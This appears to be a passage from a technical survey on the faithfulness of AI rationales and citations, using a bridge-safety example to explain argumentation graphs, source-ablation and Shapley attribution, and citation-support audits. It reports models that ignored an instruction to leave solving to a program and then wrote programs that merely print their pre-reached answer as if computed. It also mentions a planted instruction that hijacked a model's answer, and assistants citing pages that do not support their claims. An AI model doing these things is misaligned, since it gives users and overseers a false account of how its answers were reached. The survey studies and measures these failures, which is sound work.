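Catching such errors automatically is hard. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model revises its code whenever the solver returns an error message. This repairs programs that don't run, but a program with the strain comparison reversed still runs without an error. The paper calls the result "a rigorous formal proof", but a conclusion that follows from the program can still be wrong about the bridge. By contrast, *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) treats error-free translation as an idealized case and adds a way to loosen the logic when the translation fails or the question has no unique answer.

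#### When the model solves the problem first

A program can also hide the fact that the model reached the answer without it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, logic and planning puzzles. The models were told to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of attempts the model still did some of the solving in its chain of thought, and in 77% it wrote a complete answer there.

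Of the 1,791 programs that ran, most worked out the answer from scratch, but 163 (9%) reused something from the chain of thought. Of these, 47 only printed an answer the model had already found, 88 had some of the model's decisions written into the code, and 28 searched in a way that led back to the model's answer. A program that only prints an answer such as "safe" is post-rationalization, because the solver contributes nothing to the answer.

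Checking the output doesn't expose programs that print the model's earlier answer instead of doing their own search. All 26 programs that printed a correct earlier answer passed, and all 19 that printed a wrong one failed. When the earlier answer was wrong, 32% of the programs that did their own search found the right one. Language models did most of the labeling, and in separate checks their labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs and 38 of 40 programs.

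Warnings in the prompt reduced the premature solving by only about a quarter. Withholding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced times, places and durations with names such as T1 and L1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The amount of text devoted to solving fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. They tested this with two models on two kinds of scheduling problem, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem.

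The bridge system could do the same with log B. If the model must write its rule for comparing strain with the limit before it sees any readings, it cannot pick the rule to suit the result. The inspector's report is harder to handle this way, because a model must read the prose to turn it into a value.

### Sources as arguments for and against a claim

Strict logic does not handle inconclusive evidence well. An argumentation graph, formally called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, represents the strength of such evidence with numbers. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. Links show which arguments support or attack others, and a fixed rule calculates the final strengths from the base scores and links.

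Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and then rate how compelling each is. In a deeper version the model also writes an argument for and against each of those. The rule they use is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths of all the supporters, $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, into a single number, and does the same for the attackers:

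$$v_s = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - s_i)$$

Without any supporters, $v_s$ is 0. The rule then moves the claim from its base score $v_0$ towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \end{cases}$$

Take "the bridge is safe to reopen" as the claim, with a base score of 0.5 and every source at 0.8. A, C and D support it and B attacks it:

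$$v_s = 1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992, \qquad v_a = 0.8, \qquad \sigma = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.192 = 0.596$$

Without the two news stories, support and attack are both 0.8 and the claim stays at 0.5. The whole difference from 0.5 therefore comes from these two copies, as it did in the probability calculation, and the rule has no way to detect copies.

Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true only if its strength is above 0.5, so counting the copies would change their system's answer from keeping the bridge closed to reopening it. The strengths are also not probabilities, so an engineer cannot compare 0.596 with the 99% threshold that the harm from a collapse might require.

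#### Contesting a score

A reader who disagrees with a number can change it and run the rule again. The table shows what happens to the bridge claim.

| Change | Support | Attack | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.8 | 0.596 |
| Lower A to 0.5, because the inspector only looked at the surface | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Raise B to 0.95, because the sensors were calibrated last week | 0.992 | 0.95 | 0.521 |
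| Remove C and D as copies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Remove C and D, and lower A to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

If an engineer doubts the inspection and lowers A's score, the claim's score barely changes while the copies, C and D, remain. Once they are removed, the same reduction in A's score lowers the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.35.

The graph also lets the reader calculate how much the remark about sensor drift affects the claim, which an ordinary rationale leaves them to guess. Suppose the remark enters as an argument that attacks B, with a base score of 0.6. B's strength falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and with the copies removed the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.32) = 0.74. An engineer who objects that nobody has shown these sensors drift can lower the base score from 0.6 to 0.1, which raises B's strength to 0.72 and lowers the claim's to 0.54.

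Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side cannot weaken the claim, and raising the score of one on the other side cannot strengthen it. In their example, a user spots a fallacy in an argument against a true claim and lowers the argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict from false to true. Such a correction may have no effect, though. If any supporter has a strength of 1, then $v_s$ is 1 whatever the other supporters' scores are.

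#### Retrieved passages as arguments

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from retrieved documents. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The model then lists the pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and the system links each pair in both directions. Every base score is 0.5.

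Because the passages affect each other in circles, the system updates all the strengths repeatedly until they settle. It uses a rule called quadratic energy. For an argument with base score β, let E be the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. Its new strength is

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,h(E) - \beta\,h(-E), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\max(x,0)^2}{1+\max(x,0)^2}$$

This makes copied sources more harmful. Suppose the model labels A, C and D as supporting one another and contradicting B. The three texts raise each other to a strength of about 0.87 and push B down to 0.06, and the claim settles at 0.93. With A and B alone, it stays at 0.5. (The system counts 0.5 as true, so it would reopen the bridge even on a tie.)

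Zhu and colleagues also turn large graphs into short explanations, which say that a claim is "accepted because" of its strongest supporter "even though" it has a strongest attacker. For the bridge, such an explanation would cite one of the three texts against log B and leave out the other two, although the repetition raised the claim from 0.5 to 0.93. A summary of the graph may therefore be unfaithful even though the full graph is faithful by construction.

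#### Reusable graphs

Corrections to these graphs apply to one case only. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which corrections also apply to later cases. ArgEval uses clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, a brain tumor, to build one general graph for each treatment. Each argument has a formal condition, such as a condition on the patient's level of physical functioning. For a new patient, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the system removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

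A city could build such a graph for all its bridges, with an argument that discounts strain readings only if the sensors are overdue for calibration. If an engineer corrected that argument for one bridge, the correction would apply to all of them, even if it was mistaken.

### Where the numbers come from

Freedman and colleagues write that the arguments and the rule faithfully determine the final decision. This is true once the scores are set, but a language model produces those scores, and a model that already leans towards "safe" could write a weak argument for the other side or rate log B at 0.4. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) acknowledges that its framework fixes the range of the base scores but leaves the values to an assessor, and suggests that a separate model could do the scoring. The engineer could go further and borrow the idea of withheld values, asking for a rating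 of the log's reliability without revealing which answer the log favors.

ArgRAG also leaves retrieval unexplained, as *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) points out. If the search had missed log B, the graph would show a well-supported claim with no attackers.

The claim's own base score matters most. If the bridge claim started at 0.9, an exact tie between A and B would leave it at 0.9. Freedman and colleagues tried two base scores, a fixed 0.5 and the model's own confidence that the claim was true. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 74% to 76% of the time with the fixed score and 80% to 83% with its own confidence. That confidence alone, without any arguments, gave 82%. The more accurate version therefore gets much of its accuracy from a number that nothing in the graph explains.

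### The cost in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues concluded that their method performs about as well as chain-of-thought prompting, while Zhu and colleagues reported large gains for ArgRAG. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG judged 89.8% of public health claims correctly, compared with 67.0% for ordinary retrieval. However, ordinary retrieval was a weak baseline, since the model scored 83.8% with no documents. ArgRAG also asks the model directly whenever it finds every passage irrelevant, and those answers don't come from a graph.

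Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested both methods with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. On 2,186 questions about debates and discussions, such as which side won, Freedman and colleagues' method was right on 65.69% and the model alone on 74.38%. This comparison used the neutral starting score, which is usually the weaker option. On fact-checking, ArgRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval in all six settings. The table gives the accuracy with ten passages and includes two methods that Han and colleagues devised.

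| Method | What produces the answer | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Language model | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | Fixed rule | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qnt-Arg | Fixed rule | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| Qlt-Arg | Language model | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |

Qlt-Arg lets the more credible of two conflicting passages attack the other, and accepts a passage if nothing attacks it or if accepted passages defeat all its attackers. The number of copies doesn't matter, so if log B has the highest credibility, it defeats A, C and D together. But the system then gives a language model all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted ones, and nothing forces the model's answer to follow the list. Qlt-Arg therefore achieves its advantage on CONFACT without guaranteeing that the stated reasons determine the answer.

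The fixed rule doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On the debates, Qnt-Arg reached 78.41%. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments and asked it to decide, accuracy was 73.92%, or 75.07% if the model also saw the links and scores. The graph's contents matter more. Qnt-Arg builds its arguments from what the speakers said, and a second model, which rates fixed answer options, provides the claim's starting score. Replacing that score with 0.5 cut accuracy to 74.75%, close to that of the language model alone.

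ArgEval's results also depend heavily on how it is set up. Across its eight variants, each run with two models, the scores matched the correct treatment labels between 44% and 88% of the time, while the same models without graphs matched them 86% and 88% of the time. The matching is lenient because the accepted ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" meet or overlap at 0.5. With the neutral starting score, a treatment whose graph has no applicable arguments stays at 0.5 and so may match any label.

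Defenders of these methods reply that the main point is the user's ability to dispute an answer, not accuracy. Freedman and colleagues argue that a user can dispute an ordinary model's answer only by prompting it again, with no assurance that this will have the intended effect, whereas a correction to a graph has an effect in a known direction. This is a real advantage for decisions such as whether to reopen a bridge, where an engineer will review the answer anyway.

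Letting reviewers change scores makes up for the lost accuracy only if they correct enough errors. In the debate comparison, the graph method was wrong in 34.31% of cases and was 8.69 points less accurate than the model alone. Reviewers would have to correct about a quarter of its errors, without making any right answers wrong, to match the unreviewed model. The proof about corrections doesn't show which score to change, and it holds equally when a reader changes a correct score to a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues left tests with human users for later work.

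## Measuring which sources the answer depended on

When a formula computes the answer from the rationale, an engineer can see what each source contributed. In most systems, a language model writes both the rationale and the answer, so the engineer has to measure each source's influence by testing the model. The usual method is ablation, which means removing a source and checking how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer.

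### Causing a statement and supporting it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the sources that led a model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. The two give different results when a model misreads its material, as in the earlier example of the wrong units in log B. Corroborative attribution finds nothing there, because no source supports the resulting statement about the strain. A contributive method should point to B, where the engineer can discover the mistake. If the system wrote the sentence from parametric knowledge, a contributive method should credit no source, even if one agrees with it.

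In practice, the sentences that influence an answer often also support it. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) used causal scores to choose citations for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o judge whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The citations scored 68.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines completeness and precision. Earlier experimenters who prompted the same model to write its own citations got a score of 19.7. The sentences chosen by causal score therefore supported the model's statements much better than the ones it named. GPT-4o judged only support, so the comparison doesn't test whether the causal scores correctly identified which sentences influenced the model.

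### Removing one source at a time

Suppose the bridge system gives "safe to reopen" a probability of 0.9 whenever its prompt contains A, C or D, and 0.1 otherwise. Log B makes no difference.

Leave-one-out ablation removes each source in turn and records how much the probability of the original answer falls. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

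where R is the answer, Q the question and C the full set of sources. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the old one is, given the shortened prompt.

If only A contained the inspector's conclusion, removing it would cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, a fall of 0.8 (or 2.20 in natural logarithms). But C and D repeat the conclusion, so the probability stays at 0.9 when any one of the three is removed. All four sources score zero, as they would if the system had answered from memory, although removing A, C and D together would almost certainly have changed the answer.

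### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values avoid this result by also measuring what a source adds when others are missing. They come from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with an empty prompt, add the sources one at a time in random order, and note how much the probability changes as each one arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

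$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all sources, S is a subset without source i, and f(S) is the probability of the original answer when the prompt contains only the sources in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the bridge case, A changes the probability only if it arrives before both C and D, which happens in a third of the orders. Its value is therefore 0.8/3, or 0.267. C and D have the same value as A, and B has a value of zero. The four values add up to 0.8, the difference between the probability with all the sources and the probability with none.

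### ContextCite

With many sources, there are too many combinations to try all of them, so ContextCite tries a random selection and fits a simple model to the results.

1. Choose a subset of the sources at random, with each source equally likely to stay or go. Record the choice as a vector v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
2. Give the model only the kept sources and compute the probability p that it assigns to its original answer.
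3. Convert p to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while a straight line doesn't, so logits are easier to fit.
4. Repeat this n times, typically between 32 and 256.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from v, using the LASSO method, which penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
6. Use each source's weight as its score.

With $y_i$ as the logit from trial i, a weight $w_j$ for each source and a constant b, the fit minimizes

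$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

A larger λ sets more weights to zero. This suits the problem because, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found, only a few sources usually matter to any one statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the answer. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so 32 trials were enough for a good fit.

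The effects of the bridge sources don't add up like that, because any one of A, C and D is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A linear fit on raw probabilities, with all subsets equally likely and no penalty, gives A a weight equal to the average probability with A minus the average without it. With A, the probability is always 0.9. Without A, three quarters of the subsets contain at least one of C and D, so the average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A's weight is therefore 0.20, and C and D have the same weight.

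Each additional copy lowers the individual scores. The table shows one source's score as the number of sources with the same conclusion grows.

| Sources with the conclusion | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit on raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.025 |

Using logits doesn't solve the problem. Without a penalty, ContextCite's fit would give A, C and D a weight of 1.10 each, while a single source with the same effect would get 4.39. The fitted model would also predict a probability of 0.5 for a prompt with none of the three, when the true probability is 0.1. The penalty makes this worse because it shrinks all the weights by a similar amount, which can reduce three small weights to zero but leave a single large one above zero.

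### Testing the scores

Because these scores are claims about what happens when sources disappear, removing sources can also test them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer after removing the k highest-scoring sources together:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q)$$

A bigger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. For the bridge, the drop is zero at k = 1 and k = 2 for every method. At k = 3, it is 2.20 for a method that ranks A, C and D above B. Leave-one-out gives all four sources the same score, so it has a one in four chance of picking the right three.

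The linear datamodeling score evaluates all the scores, not just the highest. The experimenter removes random subsets of sources, predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and calculates the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A correlation of 1 means the scores rank every removal correctly. Over all 16 subsets of the bridge sources, equal scores for A, C and D and zero for B give a correlation of only 0.61, because the sum of the scores keeps rising as more copies appear but the probability doesn't.

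ContextCite did better than the alternatives on both measures, even with 32 trials, for two small models on question answering and news summaries. The second measure favors it somewhat, because ContextCite learns from the same kind of random removals that the measure tests. An experiment with a known cause provides more independent evidence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in the context that took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

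The alternatives required less computation. One adds up the model's attention weights for each source, which determine how much it draws on earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another. Another relies on gradients, like one of the two methods that Admoni and colleagues used to rank words. A third measures how similar each source is in meaning to the answer. It doesn't use the model that wrote the answer, so it can't show whether the answer depended on the source.

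### What the measurements cost

The number of times the model has to process the prompt depends on the method.

| Method | Rule for d sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 16 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 10d, or 2^d if smaller | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen in advance | 16 cover every subset | 32–256 | 32–256 |

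The rule for sampled values comes from Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. They start from KernelSHAP, an existing method that fits a linear model to a sample of subsets, weighted so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. They pair each subset they draw with the documents it leaves out (A and B, then C and D). They then refit the linear model 200 times on smaller samples of these results and average the fits, which requires no further calls to the language model. In tests with five documents, where they could also compute the exact Shapley values, averaging brought the estimates significantly closer to the exact values at moderate sample sizes.

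The greater precision made little practical difference. Randl and colleagues tested how well each method's ranking predicted what happened when they masked the documents piece by piece, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. With 20 samples, KernelSHAP scored 0.71 with or without averaging, and exact values scored 0.72. ContextCite scored 0.38, and MIRAGE, which combines document removal with gradients, scored 0.25. These two figures aren't comparable with the others. Both methods give a document one score for the whole answer, but the test required a score for every token, so the researchers spread the single score evenly across the tokens. LIME, which is very close to ContextCite but applied to each token, scored 0.71, which suggests that the even spreading caused much of the gap.

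The three methods took about the same time. Writing an answer from ten documents and attributing it took 27.7 seconds on average with the new method, 28.9 with MIRAGE and 31.5 with ContextCite. The averages are over only ten questions, and individual times ranged from about 19 to 42 seconds for each method.

Leave-one-out becomes expensive with long contexts, because each extra source adds another run and makes every run longer. *AttriBoT* combines several ways to save work:

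- The model reuses its computations for the text that comes before the removed source. This made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast with almost no change in the scores.
- The experimenter removes whole paragraphs first, and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer. On one set of questions, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version. For a 1-billion-parameter model it was 0.88.
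- The small model discards unimportant sources, and the large model scores the rest.

Together these made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and attributing an answer could take a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues report that *AttriBoT* matches ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. However, they define accuracy as finding the sources with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to find. In the bridge example, even a perfect approximation of the leave-one-out scores would give four zeros.

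The paragraph shortcut assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of removing its sentences one by one. This held very well on the questions tested, with a correlation of 0.97, but it fails when a paragraph contains copies. If A, C and D were sentences in one paragraph, the sum would be zero, while removing the whole paragraph would have an effect of 0.8. The shortcut would correctly select the paragraph but then measure no effect from removing any one of its sentences.

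### Facts that appear in several places

Copies are common in ordinary documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a poll in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and the text beside it on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The benchmark, a standard set of test questions, lists only the chart on page 7 as the correct location.

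In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5% had such a copy outside the listed location. A language model annotated the questions, and two people checked 60 questions from this benchmark and a second one. They found copies that the model had missed. Correcting for these would raise the rate to roughly 30% to 33%, but the correction is based on very few questions. Copies were most common for questions about financial reports, at 14 of 26 in a larger sample.

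Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies of a fact affect ablation. They gave four models six pages that contained a fact and at least one copy, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They covered the listed location, then every known location, and checked whether the answer was still correct.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the listed location covered | Still correct with every known location covered |
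|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering one of the places where the fact appeared made no difference, but covering all of them led to a wrong answer. Removing one passage at a time would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, and InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance to confirm that the covering worked. They failed mainly because the fact was still visible somewhere, such as in a picture, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

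They also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When a fact appeared once, the passage containing it ranked between second and third on average. When there was a copy, the listed passage ranked thirteenth and received about a third of the usual score. The scores for all the fact's locations added up to about the usual score for one, so ContextCite had split the score among them, as the linear fit does for the bridge. The rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 trials, so these averages are more reliable than the scores for any one question.

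#### Scoring against one correct location

Copies of a fact also distort tests that accept only one location as correct. In one test, four search systems ranked the pages of each document. When the fact also appeared on another page, the usual scoring understated by 13 to 24 percentage points how often the top result contained it.

The effect on citations was less uniform. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 published systems on a second benchmark, giving credit for copies. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and a small Qwen model trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. Some of the benchmark's lists of correct citations contained several copies of the same fact, so the old scoring penalized systems that cited one sufficient passage instead of all the copies.

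In the bridge example, accepting copies would make citing news story C as good as citing the inspector's report, A. That is reasonable if the citation only has to support the claim, but an engineer who wants to know where the conclusion came from still needs A.

### Removing sources as a group

The engineer has to remove A, C and D together to find out whether the answer depended on the inspector's conclusion. The probability of "safe" then falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Trying every possible group would take as much computation as calculating exact Shapley values, but if the system has already identified which sources share an origin, the engineer can use that to choose which groups to try.

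Where nobody has annotated the copies, a program can look for them. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in one sentence, search for passages that might contain it, and check whether each passage established the fact on its own. On the pages given to the models, covering the passages it accepted had 78% of the effect of covering every annotated copy. Covering every passage that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as well, but it hid three times as much of the page, because a number such as "41%" can appear for unrelated reasons. Across whole documents, the model's search missed almost half of the pages with copies.

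*SelfCite* applies group removal to the citations themselves. For a statement r with cited sentences E, Chuang and colleagues calculate two quantities:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences. The hold is near zero or above if they are enough without the rest. Their sum is the score of the citation. The bridge gives the following values:

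| Sources cited | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| A, C and D | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| A, B, C and D | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Citing A alone is sufficient but not necessary, and the score is higher for the full set of copies. The score also doesn't drop when the irrelevant log is added. Chuang and colleagues had to deal with such padding separately, by limiting citation length and by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter training examples so that the model couldn't succeed just by citing more.

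The system samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest score. This raised the judged citation quality from 73.8 to 77.5, and further training on the preferred citations raised it to 79.1. The system chooses citations after writing the statement, but it bases its choice on a measured effect, so they needn't be post-rationalizations.

Yuan and colleagues point out that if A and C both contain the conclusion, no combination of removals can reveal which of them the model used. To find out, the engineer would have to plant a different detail in each copy or trace the computation inside the model.

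### Strange prompts and missing probabilities

A prompt with sources missing may be unlike anything the model normally receives. A sentence beginning "He also inspected the deck" makes little sense once the sentence naming the inspector is gone. ContextCite removes half of the sources on average, and when there are four sources, it removes all of them in one of every sixteen trials. The model may then be less likely to answer "safe" because it has nothing to read, rather than because it lost a particular piece of evidence.

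A control helps to separate the two. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines with the same total area as the copies, only 3.7% to 10.1% of the models' answers changed. For the bridge, the engineer could replace A, C and D with three texts of similar length about another bridge. If "safe" becomes as unlikely as it is when A, C and D are missing, the loss of the inspector's conclusion is probably responsible.

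The result also depends on which text is scored. The bridge rationale names "the inspector's report (A)", and those words become improbable when A is removed, even if the verdict didn't depend on A. Scoring only the last sentence, "The bridge is therefore safe to reopen", can instead hide a dependence on A. ContextCite scores a sentence given everything the model had already written, so the prompt would still include the rationale's statement that the inspector found no damage, which acts as another copy of A's finding. It is better to score the opening words, "safe to reopen", because they come before the rationale. If a system writes its reasons first, the engineer can remove the sources and have it generate the whole response again.

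All the scores above require the probability of a fixed text, which the providers of closed models often don't reveal. *AttriBoT*'s small substitute models come from the same family as the large one, so they may not be available either. The remaining option is to run the system repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If an answer's true probability is 0.9, a hundred runs estimate it with a standard error of 0.03. Doing this for all 16 subsets of the bridge sources would take 1,600 runs, but comparing the full prompt with one that lacks A, C and D takes only 200. Even 20 runs of each would easily distinguish 0.9 from 0.1.

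### Comparing the scores with the rationale

A rationale gives each source a role, which implies how removing that source should affect the answer. Removing a source that counted in favor of the answer should make the answer less likely, while removing one that counted against it should make the answer more likely. If the system set a source aside completely, removing it should change nothing. The table applies this to the bridge.

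| Claim in the rationale | Test | Probability of "safe" | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector found no structural damage | Remove A, C and D | 0.9 → 0.1 | The answer depended on his conclusion |
| Two news stories confirm this | Remove C and D | stays at 0.9 | The stories added nothing while A was present |
| The log deserves less weight | Remove B | stays at 0.9 | The log had no effect on the answer |
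| Sensors of this type tend to drift | None | – | No source contains this remark, so there is nothing to remove |

Removing A alone also leaves the probability at 0.9, so the measurements fit a simple rationale: "The answer rests on the inspector's conclusion, which A, C and D all contain." They don't justify presenting the report as the main basis and the stories as confirmation.

A fixed cutoff for deciding which sources the system used can give the wrong result here. Randl and colleagues count a document as important if its share of the positive scores is more than 1.5 times an equal share. With four sources, the cutoff is 37.5%. A, C and D have a third each, so none of them would count, and a checker using the cutoff would mark all three citations as unfaithful. Adding the scores of sources with a common origin before applying the cutoff avoids this.

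A document's rank in the search results does not reliably show how much it influenced the answer. With Llama on one set of questions, Randl and colleagues found that the top search result was outside the three most influential documents up to 77.5% of the time. With Qwen on another set, the figure was as low as 16%. Some of the mismatch may come from overlapping passages, which have such similar scores that small differences decide their order.

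The zero for log B is the hardest result to interpret. The system may have discounted the log because it judged the sensors unreliable, as stated in the rationale, or it may have ignored the log entirely. Removing B gives the same result either way. The engineer can test this by adding a line to B saying that a technician calibrated the sensors last week. If the system discounted the log because of sensor drift, "safe" should become less likely.

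## Checking the citations

A citation can fail in two ways. The cited source may not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the system took the claim from somewhere else. A reader can find the first fault by opening the source. Finding the second takes an experiment, such as removing or changing the source, because the fault is in how the system worked. The check for support comes first because it takes less work and needs no access to the system.

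### Does the source support the claim?

The evaluator splits the answer into claims, notes which citations accompany each one, and compares them with the sources. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define the two usual scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. The bridge rationale contains four claims about the evidence:

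| Claim | Cited sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector found no structural damage | A | Yes |
| Two news stories confirm this | C, D | Yes, if "confirm" only means that they report the same finding |
| The strain is above the limit | B | Yes |
| Sensors of this type tend to drift | None | No citation to check |

All four citations support their claims, so precision is 100%. Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 75%.

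These scores depend on decisions that are rarely clear from a published percentage. The table leaves out the conclusion that the bridge is safe to reopen, which has no citation. Counting it as a fifth claim would lower recall to 60%. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge is told to give zero to any uncited claim that needs a source but to exempt summaries of claims already cited. Because the journalists only copied the inspector, a strict judge might also reject "confirm", which would lower recall on the four claims to 50%.

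Precision is perfect here even though C and D add nothing to A. Citing such copies can even raise the score on another measure, citation thoroughness, which *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines as the number of correct citations divided by the number of pairs in which a source supports a claim. C and D also support the first claim, the inspector's finding, so there are six such pairs. The rationale cites four of them, or 67%. Citing C and D for the first claim as well would raise the score to 100%.

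### Support rates of current assistants

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above some search results. WashU (2026) describes an audit in which researchers ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims against the cited pages. The pages supported about 89% of the claims, and the other 11% lacked support or contradicted the page. These errors occurred even though the cited sites had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results.

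Research assistants, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, did worse in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). For the 11 proprietary models tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. For example, almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported only 48% of its claims. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will miss most of these errors.

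Support also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They blame information overload, though longer searches may also have led the models to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Their software may have counted too many failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that were not meant to have a citation.

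Older figures for such assistants are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites rates from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, both from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from the same benchmark but used different models, a different judge and different rules, so their lower figures don't show that assistants have become worse.

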